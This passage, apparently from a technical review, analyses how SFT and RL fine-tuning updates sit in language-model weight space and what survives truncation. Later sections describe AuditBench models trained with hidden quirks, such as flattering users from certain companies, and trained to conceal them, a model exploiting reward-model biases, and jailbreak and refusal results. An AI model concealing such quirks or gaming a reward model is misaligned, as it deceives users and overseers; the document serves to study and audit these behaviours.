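(PPO is an older RL method. RAFT trains the model on its own successful answers.)

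Klear-Reasoner's SFT update is 145 times the size of its RL update, so it would disturb W's spectrum far more even if both pointed in random directions. Where the sizes are similar, between 0.5% and 0.7%, the drift is similar too. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an even wider gap, with an average norm of 7.4 for SFT updates and 0.03 for RL updates. The difference in size has practical consequences, but it isn't evidence that RL avoids particular directions.

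Zhu and colleagues' best-controlled comparison uses two models each trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by SFT and one by RL. The models have similar math performance, but the comparison does not control for the size of their updates.

Qi and colleagues examined the same two models and found updates nearly identical in size and direction, which would contradict Zhu and colleagues. This result is probably an artifact of subtracting the wrong starting checkpoint. Qi and colleagues list the starting point as Qwen3-14B, which Qwen had already post-trained, but Zhu and colleagues found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights exactly equal those of Qwen3-14B-Base. Only the checkpoint the RL model was trained from would match so closely. If Qi and colleagues did subtract Qwen3-14B, both of their updates consist mainly of Qwen's own post-training in reverse. The size they report, about 8% of W, is also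 close to what Altaf measured for Qwen's post-training of the 8B model.

### Which weights change, and the rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues' evidence that RL updates avoid the main directions comes from the positions of the individual weights that change. They rebuild W from its top k directions and mark the largest entries of the result as "principal weights". If half of a matrix's weights are principal, half of the weights that RL changes should be principal by chance. The measured share was below chance across the layers, while weights of small magnitude changed more often than chance would predict.

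Rounding could produce the same pattern. In bf16, a weight near 0.04 has to move eight times as far as one near 0.005 before its stored value changes, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues think precision amplifies the pattern rather than causing it, but a count of changed positions cannot easily distinguish the two. The count also can't show that SFT targets principal weights, because SFT changed up to 99.4% of all weights. The evidence for that half of the claim is that earlier methods that restrict SFT to principal weights or directions work well.

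To test whether the pretrained geometry causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, the output matrix multiplies vectors that the value matrix produces, so applying the same rotation to both matrices makes the rotations cancel. They rotated layer 25 this way, and in layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

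They call this collapse in position overlap strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the update. It shows only that the positions of the update's large entries depend on the coordinates used to write W. The rotation leaves every singular value of W unchanged and expresses the same computation in new coordinates. Plain gradient descent from the rotated weights would produce the original update in rotated form, with the same effect on the model at every step, but its large entries would be in different places. Position overlap would therefore collapse even if the update kept the same relation to W's principal directions. A better test would rotate the second update back before comparing the two.

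### Forcing RL onto the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues also restricted which weights RL could train. The policy moved away from its starting point most slowly when only the principal half of the weights was trainable. Training the non-principal and small weights together, about 70% of the total, closely matched the path and final accuracy of ordinary RL. This experiment is better evidence than the position counts because it tests what each set of weights can learn.

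The evidence from LoRA variants is more mixed. PiSSA starts the trainable matrices from W's strongest directions, so training acts on those directly. Zhu and colleagues found no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RLVR, and PiSSA often collapsed at higher learning rates. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, built an adapter on the opposite principle, starting it from the small and non-principal weights. They compared it with PiSSA, with ordinary LoRA and with MiLoRA, which starts from W's weakest directions. These are averages of their scores on four math benchmarks:

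| Adapter | Starts from | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRA | small and non-principal weights | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PiSSA | strongest directions of W | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| MiLoRA | weakest directions of W | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| LoRA | random | 31.4 | 21.7 |

GeoRA does best, as expected from Zhu and colleagues' account, but PiSSA comes second on both models, so RL can evidently make progress along the principal directions at a suitable learning rate. But on Qwen3-8B-Base, PiSSA lowered the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 76.8 to 72.0, while LoRA raised it to 81.1. MiLoRA also degraded rapidly at high learning rates, so this instability isn't specific to the principal directions.

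### Updates in W's own coordinates

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem with positions by writing each update in the coordinates of W's singular directions, which splits the update into three parts. The diagonal part strengthens or weakens existing pairs of input and output directions. The off-diagonal part connects the input direction of one pair to the output direction of another. The null part lies outside the span of W's singular directions and exists only when W isn't square, because one side then has more dimensions than W has singular directions.

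They found 26–56% of the energy in the null part and interpret it as routing through directions that W didn't use. But the shape of the matrices accounts for almost all of that share. A random m by n update has a fraction 1 − min(m, n)/max(m, n) of its energy in the null part. The last column shows this fraction averaged over the seven types of matrix in each layer.

| Model after SFT | Measured null share | Share for a random update |
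|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.5% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two runs | 54.8%, 55.6% | 59.2% |

A random update would put about 0.01% to 0.02% of its energy in the diagonal part. The measured share was at most 1.1% for RL and for nine of the eleven SFT updates, but 15% and 20% for the other two, which distilled a stronger model's reasoning into a smaller one. Heavy SFT can therefore rescale W's existing directions far more than chance would. For most RL updates the reported share is 0.1% or less, which is too coarse to tell whether it is below or slightly above that of a random update.

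Removing the diagonal part rarely hurt performance much. Of 25 updates that had improved math performance, 24 stayed within 4.3 points of the full model. The other, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often got stuck repeatedly reconsidering its reasoning. In most of the 24 cases, the deleted part was too small for the result to be informative. Klear-Reasoner's SFT is the most informative case because its diagonal part was large. Removing that part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random component of the same size lowered it by 15.2.

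Qi and colleagues find no clear separation between SFT and RL in any of these shares. Their diagonal covers all of W's directions, including the weak ones, so it doesn't isolate the principal directions. The direct measure from the first section, the share of the update's energy between W's top k input and output directions, would isolate them.

### Which ingredient of RL matters

SFT and RL differ in several ways at once, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, changed one ingredient at a time. They trained rank-16 LoRA updates on math problems for eight Llama and Qwen models, using four methods:

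- SFT on reference answers.
- SFT on the model's own correct answers.
- The same stored answers, but with each one's reward measured relative to the average for its prompt.
- GRPO, which also generates fresh answers during training.

GRPO concentrated its update in fewer directions as training went on, at every learning rate. At moderate learning rates, SFT spread its update over more directions after about 25 steps. At low learning rates, the directions of the GRPO update also turned faster than those of the SFT update. Both differences appeared at the third method, so they came from subtracting the group average, not from generating fresh answers. This fits the theory section's point that what a group's answers have in common largely cancels in GRPO.

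How much an update's direction differs from that of an SFT update seems to depend on whether the model trains on stored answers or generates new ones. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the fraction of a GRPO update lying off the SFT direction was 0.67 with stored answers and 0.998 with newly generated ones. DPO usually trains on stored pairs, so results from online RL may not apply to it.

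Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared updates with the main directions of the activations (the vectors a layer receives) instead of the main directions of W. Alignment updates to the query and key matrices favored the activations' main directions under every objective they tried from one checkpoint. Their theory predicted this, because the input side of each gradient is the layer's input itself. An update can therefore lie outside W's main directions while following those of the activations.

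### Intruder dimensions

LoRA changes W's top directions in a distinctive way. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues decomposed weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They computed the cosine between each of the ten strongest output directions of the new matrix and every output direction of the old one. A new direction is an intruder dimension if even its highest cosine falls below a chosen threshold.

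An intruder is a direction that is strong in the new matrix but matches no single direction of W. It can still lie within the space W already used. In 4096 dimensions, for example, an equal mix of all of W's directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

In Llama 2-7B, LoRA updates of rank 256 and below produced intruders. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, and neither did a rank-2048 LoRA trained on math. A low-rank update concentrates its whole effect in a few directions, so one of them is more likely to rival W's strongest. Rank isn't the only cause, since changing the fixed scale on the LoRA update made every rank produce intruders at about the same task accuracy. Intruders therefore depend more on the training method than on what the model learned.

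The number of intruders correlates with forgetting, meaning worse performance on pretraining text or unrelated tasks. The rank correlation was 0.971 in RoBERTa, across learning rates and stages of training, and 0.59 in Llama 2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the trained task in either model.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested causation by weakening the top intruder in each matrix. In a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on math, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and cost 0.1% in task accuracy. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. So the intruders did cause part of the forgetting, and the task didn't need them at full strength. This doesn't show that the task could do without them entirely. It does show that the strongest new direction in a fine-tuned matrix can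 be mostly a side effect. (A later section compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a misaligned persona.)

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on one task. But when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row with LoRA, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

According to another account of full fine-tuning, from 2025, it mainly amplifies W's largest singular values and turns the leading directions toward the new task, while the weaker directions stay stable. Shuttleworth and colleagues likewise describe full fine-tuning as working through directions W already has. The turning is also compatible with their results, because a direction can turn by up to 53 degrees and still have a cosine of at least 0.6 with its original direction. The two accounts differ on the size of the changes, which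 Shuttleworth and colleagues describe as small. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that strong amplification is confined to heavy SFT. In lighter runs, with updates below 4% of W, no singular value moved by more than about 0.3% of the largest on average.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes rotation of the pretrained weights' top directions and reports a better balance between the trained math task and other tasks than ordinary SFT achieves. Much of SFT's effect on these directions may therefore be unnecessary for learning the trained task.

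### Safety training and unused output directions

None of these comparisons isolates safety training. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did so early on in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, mainly using a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each prompt combined a task with some text, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". After instruction tuning, they trained the model to answer unsafe prompts with a null token. They tried supervised training, DPO and unlearning, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answer.

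Jain and colleagues examined the first feed-forward matrix in each of the last two layers and asked whether the safety update wrote to output directions that the instruction-tuned matrix already used. The directions a matrix never writes to form its left null space. Real matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so the researchers counted as used only the strongest directions that together hold 99% of the energy. For each output direction of the update, they then computed the length of the component outside the used space.

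That component was very large, again partly because of the matrix's shape. This type of matrix usually has several times as many outputs as inputs, so most of its output space is unused from the start. In Llama 2-7B, where it is 11,008 by 4,096, a random output direction would have a component of about 0.79 outside the used space, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison with their baseline is better evidence, because further ordinary instruction tuning gave a clearly smaller component than safety training did. They report a similar pattern in Llama models, but they compared pretrained models with chat versions, so those updates mix safety training with everything else a chat model learns.

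Their most useful finding for question (c) is that the update's strongest input directions responded to unsafe prompts and barely at all to safe ones. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, produced activations resembling those of safe prompts, so the update hardly affected them. Scaling the update beyond its original size made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its answers to safe prompts. In this small model, a few strong directions of ΔW accounted for much of the refusal while pointing mostly away from the output directions W uses. The behavior was simpler than real refusal, because every unsafe prompt called for the same token.

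*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted parts of aligned models into their unaligned counterparts and traced refusal to feed-forward matrices and to blocks in the middle of the network. This result supports Jain and colleagues' choice of matrix but not their choice of layers.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects the gradients of RL safety training into a null space so that the update has no effect on activations from general tasks. This null space consists of input directions and is computed from data, whereas Jain and colleagues measured output directions that W doesn't use. Developers can impose such a constraint, but that is little evidence of where safety updates fall without one.

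### What carries over to RL-based safety training

The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who examined two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one trained on preferences with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method. In both, W's spectrum stayed nearly identical and its top directions rotated only slightly. The three DPO updates in Qi and colleagues' collection are also small, between 0.03% and 0.7% of W.

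An update can lie outside W's principal directions and still be concentrated in relatively few directions of its own. Those three DPO updates have stable ranks of 20 to 27, compared with over 1,000 for random noise of the same shapes, although rounding distorts updates this small.

RL on values may not behave like RL on mathematics. A math checker rewards correct answers that the model already produces some of the time. Safety training may have to make refusal likely where the model almost always complied, which takes a larger change in policy. The limit on each step would still apply, but the steps could add up to a much larger update. The reward also usually comes from human preferences, or a model of them, rather than a program that checks the answer. The two preference-trained Llama models also learned general instruction following rather than refusal specifically.

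Most safety training also combines SFT with a preference or RL stage, and SFT usually accounts for most of the change in the weights. In the Llama 3 chain that Qi and colleagues measured, SFT changed the weights by 1.9% and the PPO stage by 0.1%. If SFT taught most of the refusals, we can't learn much about where they are in the weights from the location of the RL update. A developer could test this by teaching copies of one model the same refusals with SFT, DPO and online RL, scaling the three updates to equal size, and comparing how much of each lies along W's principal directions.

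## What survives when part of an update is deleted

Researchers can answer question (c), which part of the update carries the behavior, only by deleting parts of ΔW and running the model. Keeping the strongest directions usually preserves what training mainly taught. It is harder to establish what the weaker directions do, and several published claims about them go beyond the evidence.

### How a truncation test works

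The researcher truncates the update to each weight matrix, adds what is left to W(before) and tests the resulting model. Truncation also makes the update smaller, so a behavior may disappear only because the kept directions are too weak. The rescaling described in the first section rules this out, but the enlarged directions may have side effects that they did not have at their trained strength. Testing the model with and without rescaling would distinguish these effects.

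The test also needs a comparison, because deleting most of an update may change a model no matter which directions are removed. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) has a good set of controls, although it truncates whole matrices in very small models. Keeping an average of 13 out of 128 directions in a transformer's input matrix gave 99.8% accuracy with the strongest directions, 5.5% with the weakest and 3.5% with a random selection. The three sets have the same number of directions but different amounts of energy, since the strongest directions always hold the most.

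Equal-energy controls are less common. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), which studies models of satellite data, replaced each update with a random matrix of equal energy. The random updates disturbed the main directions of W less than the real ones did. Altaf used the same kind of replacement to test math accuracy. For truncation, a simpler control is to shrink the whole update until its energy matches that of the part kept. If shrinking has the same effect as truncating, the choice of directions didn't matter. This is a real concern, because in Altaf's tests of the Timber edit, scaling the whole update changed math accuracy more than shrinking its tail did.

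Finally, the score should measure how much of the gain from training survives. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. If a truncated update has no effect, accuracy stays at 60%, which is 75% of the trained model's accuracy even though none of the gain survives.

### One direction for reasoning

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen Cai and colleagues claim that one direction carries most of the reasoning gain. Across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, keeping only the enlarged first direction of the update recovered an average of 99.17% of the trained models' reasoning accuracy. That percentage includes accuracy the models already had before training, so the share of the gain recovered is somewhat lower.

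Their most convincing result involves a skill the model barely had at the start. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, and measured how often it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate was 3% after a twentieth of the training and 65% at the end. The version with only the first direction won 62% of the time. Because the win rate started so low, that version must have kept nearly all of the gain.

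Cai and colleagues also looked at how the first direction changes math answers. They let the rank-one model write the first 20 tokens of an answer, roughly one sentence, and had the original model continue from there. The original model then performed almost as well as the fully trained one. The first direction therefore seems to affect mainly how the model begins a solution. That fits the theory, because most successful answers share a good way to begin.

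When Cai and colleagues tested other strong directions one at a time, several also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. The test shows that the first direction is sufficient when enlarged. Finding out whether it is necessary would require deleting it and keeping the rest.

They report that SFT and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) behave very differently. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, relative to the fully trained model. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. In on-policy distillation, the model trains on answers it wrote itself.

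| Training | Average size of update | First direction only | Top 1% of directions | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.3% | 71.5% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that concentration in one direction is characteristic of RL. But the results follow the size of the update exactly, and rescaling gives the first direction the strength of the whole update, which averages about 10.75 for SFT. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, random weights with a typical size of 0.02 produce singular values only up to 2.56, so a new direction that strong could easily disrupt the model.

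The truncated SFT update probably broke the model rather than just failing to improve it. Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting model for SFT, scores 62% on MATH-500 after a twentieth of a DAPO run, so without any update it presumably scores far above the truncated model's 2.5%. The contrast between SFT and RL is therefore weak evidence about where SFT stores what the model learns.

Rescaling can't explain the last column, because the top 90% of directions hold almost all the energy and hardly need enlarging. If this result holds, the weakest tenth of an SFT update's directions account for half of the model's accuracy. It needs replication, and it is hard to reconcile with Altaf's result, in which deleting about 1% of an instruct update's energy made no measurable difference.

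*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses the rank-one subspace to predict later stages of RLVR from earlier ones. It describes the restriction to one direction as a spectral denoiser that discards changes irrelevant to the task, though those changes may matter for something else.

### Are the weaker directions responsible for safety?

Ye and colleagues modified GRPO so that every ten steps it kept only the first direction of the accumulated update. The modified runs earned much less reward during training than ordinary GRPO but did almost as well on test problems, so the discarded directions apparently helped mainly with the training problems. However, the modified models scored lower on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

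Repeated truncation during training could have caused that drop, so Ye and colleagues also truncated models just once, after training, and rescaled the first direction as Cai and colleagues had. The table gives scores before and after truncation. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | SafetyBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 77.4 → 73.2 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 78.2 → 74.6 |
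| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 82.3 → 78.5 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 38.7 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 86.6 → 82.2 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 53.4 → 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 54.9 → 51.1 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 52.0 → 55.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 45.2 → 66.1 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 60.9 → 57.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions are "responsible for safety, robustness, and subtle feature alignment". The first row is hard to reconcile with this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.3 on SafetyBench. The score is 77.4 with the full update and 73.2 with only the enlarged first direction. Deleting every direction in the update does no harm, so the weaker ones can't be where the model's safety is stored. The damage must come from the enlarged first direction.

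The weaker directions may offset side effects of the first, in which case they help preserve safety only by counteracting another part of the same update. Alternatively, the first direction may be harmless at its trained strength and harmful only when enlarged several times. Running the model with only the first direction, unscaled, would distinguish these explanations, even if that direction is too weak to improve reasoning.

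In the four Qwen-based models, SafetyBench scores fall by about four points and MMLU scores by about three, so the loss looks general rather than specific to safety. SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick out the safe option, which a model can do well while still complying with harmful requests. None of these models had RL training aimed at safety.

The Llama model is the only one whose training included SFT as well as RL. Truncation raised its SafetyBench score by 21 points, so its weaker directions had evidently been lowering the score. Ye and colleagues suggest that truncation reversed some of the forgetting that SFT caused. That is plausible, but it would mean that the role of the weaker directions depends on the training.

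The experiment is also weak evidence about the random bulk, because the deleted part includes outliers. In the last layer's down-projection matrix in Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the second to seventh singular values are 48%, 45%, 43%, 39%, 39% and 38% of the first. Neighboring values here differ by up to 9%, whereas those near the top of the bulk in a noise matrix of the same shape differ by only about 0.1%. In the first layer's up-projection, by contrast, the second to fifth values are 63.97%, 63.85%, 63.75% and 63.66% of the first, about as close together as they would be in noise.

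Noise could also explain the regular decline of the weaker singular values, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training. The sorted singular values of pure noise also drop quickly at first and then decline almost linearly, with the same curve for every matrix of the same shape. The first direction doesn't always stand out, either. The second singular value is at most 70% of the first in only 20 of the model's 196 attention and feed-forward matrices.

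### Spurious cues in the tail

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. In a dataset of online comments, for example, toxic comments may mention certain identity groups more often, and a model can learn to flag the mention itself. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, Edward Sun and Dmitrii Troitskii asked whether such cues and the task occupy different parts of the update.

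They fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 7 billion parameters) and a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on four classification datasets, with three runs each. One dataset was CivilComments. In the other three, the cue to the answer was word overlap between two texts. To measure reliance on the cue, they subtracted accuracy on examples where the cue misleads from accuracy on those where it helps. They then kept between 5% and 90% of the update's directions, strongest first, without rescaling them.

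In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation reduced this gap while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The best levels kept 5–20% of the directions and reduced the gap by 23% to 68%. (Sun and Troitskii claim reductions of up to five times in their abstract, but 68% is about three times.) The measured reductions are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best level separately for each combination, using the same evaluation they report. That choice also requires knowing which examples contain the misleading cue, so the method is less "label-free" than they claim.

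They compared this with keeping the weakest directions or a random selection. On CivilComments with the smallest model, keeping the weakest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and the random selection fell in between, so the order of the directions matters. But the sets were matched by number of directions, not by energy, and they did not shrink the whole update as a control. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back toward its starting point.

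Stable accuracy could also hide some loss of the skill the training was meant to teach. The test set contains equal numbers of examples from each group, so relying less on the cue raises accuracy there and could offset that loss.

Sun and Troitskii did not calculate a noise edge. In most matrices of the smallest model, 5% to 20% of the directions is 45 to 180 directions. Altaf found an average of 22 outliers per matrix in the official instruct update for a model of the same size, so these truncations may have kept most of the outliers and deleted mainly bulk directions. If so, their result is some of the best evidence that a learned behavior can depend on the bulk.

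In a control experiment, Sun and Troitskii added a fixed marker to every negative movie review in a training set, so that the model could learn to classify reviews by the marker alone. On a test set where the marker was uninformative, the model's accuracy fell from 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after. Keeping the strongest 20% of the update's directions and deleting the rest reduced the marker's measured effect by only about a quarter. Keeping just the strongest 5% reduced it from 0.83 to 0.04, and accuracy recovered to 87%.

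Sun and Troitskii had predicted this recovery. They argue that if a cue is the only thing to learn, it takes up the whole update, so truncation can only return the model to its starting point. The result also shows that a behavior can be lost when only the strongest 5% of directions are kept, even if nothing else was trained. The part that is kept might point in the right direction but be too weak to override the model's original interpretation of the review. Rescaling that part would test this.

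### Cutting near the noise edge

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) is the most direct test of outliers against bulk because its cutoff comes from random matrix theory. It models an update as a few strong learned directions plus independent noise. Its method, DG-Hard, deletes every singular value below a threshold that Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived.

The threshold is slightly above the Marchenko-Pastur edge because a barely visible outlier contains a lot of noise. For square noise, the threshold is (4/√3)τ√n ≈ 2.31τ√n, compared with 2τ√n for the edge. In the running example, the threshold is 0.0148. A true signal of strength √3 · τ√n produces an outlier exactly at the threshold, with a squared overlap of 2/3. If the signal is weaker, keeping the outlier adds more error from noise than it removes by recovering signal, so deleting it gives a better estimate. The threshold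 is optimal for reconstructing a matrix from noisy data, but it doesn't depend on what the model does with each direction.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, then tested each of the 14 models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The table shows results for the Qwen model trained on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

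| Version | Size of update kept | Winogrande | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 63.9 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 89.7 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 |
| DG-Hard | 31% | 89.4 | 87.7 | 73.9 | 85.0 |
| Same method, lower threshold | 50% | 89.3 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| Whole update halved | 50% | 85.7 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 |

With only the outliers kept, the update has 31% of its original size and about a tenth of its energy, yet the model keeps practically all of its gain on Winogrande. Abro and Tahir did not need to rescale the outliers to get this result, which is strong evidence that the outliers contain the trained skill.

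Halving the whole update restores accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge at least as well as removing the bulk does, so the recovery doesn't show that the bulk caused the damage. In the most extreme case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 1.1%. Removing the bulk with DG-Hard restored it to 81.6%, and halving the update restored it to 85.9%, with almost no loss of medical accuracy in either case.

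Across all 14 models, DG-Hard repaired an average of 81% of the damage, and halving repaired 76%. DG-Hard had a larger advantage in preserving incidental improvements on other benchmarks, keeping 73% of them compared with 56% for halving. At least some of those improvements therefore depend on strong directions. The improvement on HellaSwag is one example, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected format.

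Abro and Tahir treat the bulk as noise that training has no reason to remove, but their own results suggest that it isn't inert. They report that models repaired by DG-Hard keep 97.3% of their accuracy on the trained task. As a share of what training had added, the Llama models lost considerably more:

| Task for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before | Fine-tuned | DG-Hard | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
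| StrategyQA | 65.2 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 44% |
| ReClor | 48.6 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 39% |
| BoolQ | 78.6 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 26% |
| RTE | 59.6 | 90.6 | 85.9 | 15% |
| Winogrande | 52.1 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 13% |

Most of these tasks involve answering questions or drawing inferences from text. Each task had only one training run, so the individual percentages are rough, but together they suggest that the deleted directions contributed to what the models learned.

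Abro and Tahir examined one Llama matrix closely to check that the deleted part looks like noise. The matrix had 30 singular values above their threshold and 3,042 at or below the noise edge. They scored the deleted part's match to the Marchenko-Pastur curve at 94%, but a truly random matrix this large should score above 99% because its singular values are so evenly arranged. Some of the bulk may also be rounding error, since they trained in bf16.

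The amount of bulk varies greatly between matrices. In the gate and up-projection matrices of the feed-forward layers, about 93% of the update's energy lies below the noise edge in both models. In the query matrices, the share is 91% for Qwen but only 2.5% for Llama. The same rule therefore deletes almost all of the update in some matrices and almost none in others.

They also measured how the fine-tuning affected refusals. Both models had safety training before the experiment, and none of the seven tasks involved harmful requests. The table shows how often each model refused harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless but alarming-sounding ones from XSTest.

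| Model and task | Harmful prompts: before, fine-tuned, DG-Hard | Harmless prompts: before, fine-tuned, DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0, 81.0, 94.5 | 2.8, 0.8, 1.2 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0, 100.0, 97.0 | 2.8, 15.6, 4.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0, 99.5, 91.5 | 2.0, 4.4, 1.2 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0, 75.5, 84.0 | 8.0, 3.6, 5.6 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5, 84.5, 87.5 | 7.6, 4.4, 6.8 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5, 79.0, 84.0 | 7.6, 4.0, 5.2 |

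DG-Hard largely reversed the changes in refusal while keeping most of the trained skill. In all four cases where fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts, it reversed more than half of the drop. It also removed most of the excess refusals that Qwen picked up from training on WikiQA, a dataset of questions and candidate answers.

Abro and Tahir attribute this to removing noise, but their safety tests don't include the halved update. Since halving repaired other damage about as well, it might have restored refusals too. The original safety training is also part of W in this experiment, so the results can't show where an update that teaches refusal would store that behavior.

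### Hidden quirks at rank one

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models that cover 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to users who appear to work at a particular company. Its developers taught the quirks with either synthetic documents that describe the behavior or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, then trained the models not to confess. All the updates use LoRA.

Researchers kept only the first direction of each update and asked the models 15 general questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks, and the test succeeded if one of them was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% for quirks taught through documents and 18–38% for quirks taught through transcripts.

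In one example, the full model gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much. The rank-one version gave an answer close to the truth, that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

The researchers hypothesize that the first direction encodes the quirk and the weaker ones encode the concealment. They did not test this, and they say there is no strong theoretical reason to expect such a clean separation. The hypothesis would be more convincing if a model with everything except the first direction concealed the quirk without having it. Shrinking the whole update would also be a useful check, because concealment might simply need a stronger update than the quirk does.

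The difference between documents and transcripts may have little to do with singular directions. Even before concealment training, models taught through documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models taught through transcripts. A model that has only seen examples of a behavior may be unable to describe it. Because the test relied mostly on self-description, the rank-one version could fail it and still have the quirk.

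Updates taught through documents tend to have lower stable ranks than those taught through transcripts. In one example the stable ranks were mostly between 1 and 2, so the first direction usually held at least half of the energy. Rank-one truncation therefore removes much less of the update here than in the RLVR experiments, where the first direction held only about 4% of the energy. Truncation also worked less well for quirks that depend on context, which fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that conditional behavior is scattered through an update's tail.

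The researchers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the model that scores answers during RL. Its update had much higher stable ranks. When they kept one direction of the update, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. When they kept two, it identified three biases. Keeping a third direction didn't raise that count, but GPT-5 also suspected that reward models were involved. A behavior made up of many habits apparently needs more than one direction, although this was a brief test on a single model.

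### The main lesson and its by-products

The table compares what each experiment deleted with what happened to the behavior.

| Experiment | Deleted | Was it below the noise edge? | Mostly survived | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | all but the first direction, which they enlarged | only partly | mathematical reasoning | safety knowledge, general knowledge |
| *Shortcuts in the Tail* | the weakest 80–95% of directions | probably most of it | classification accuracy | reliance on spurious cues |
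| Abro and Tahir | everything below a threshold just above the edge | almost all of it | the trained task | damage to other abilities, refusals |
| AuditBench | all but the first direction of a LoRA update | does not apply, as LoRA leaves no full-size bulk | quirks taught through documents | concealment |

In every row, what training mainly taught survived in the strongest directions. Most of what changed after the deletion was an unintended by-product. The exception is concealment, which AuditBench trained deliberately, but only after the quirk. These results fit the theory that patterns shared by most examples accumulate fastest. They don't establish that by-products are in the bulk, because shrinking the whole update also removes many of them.

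Refusal's survival under truncation may therefore depend on its share of the training. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on refusals, the strongest directions should carry most of the behavior. But if refusals make up 2% of a broad instruction dataset, the strongest directions may encode the general style of an assistant, and refusal could be among the first behaviors lost. None of these experiments trained a model to refuse and then deleted part of that update.

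## Whether safety and persona updates have directions of their own

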